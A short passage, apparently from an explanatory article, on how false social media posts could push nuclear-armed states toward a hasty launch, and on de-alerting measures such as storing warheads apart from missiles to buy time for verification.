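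Social media companies could slow the spread of alarming posts or publish denials, but Hayes doubts this would be enough. The usual methods for removing harmful posts take days or weeks, and a government that suddenly saw thousands of posts denying an attack might wonder why anyone needed to deny it.

The most reliable way to gain time is to make a fast launch impossible. The workshop's participants suggested lowering alert levels and storing warheads separately from missiles. A country that did this could not launch within minutes, whatever its officers believed, and would have hours to discover that a post was false. But the country might start putting the warheads back on the missiles during a crisis. Its rival could see this as preparation for an attack, especially if local residents filmed the trucks and posted the videos.
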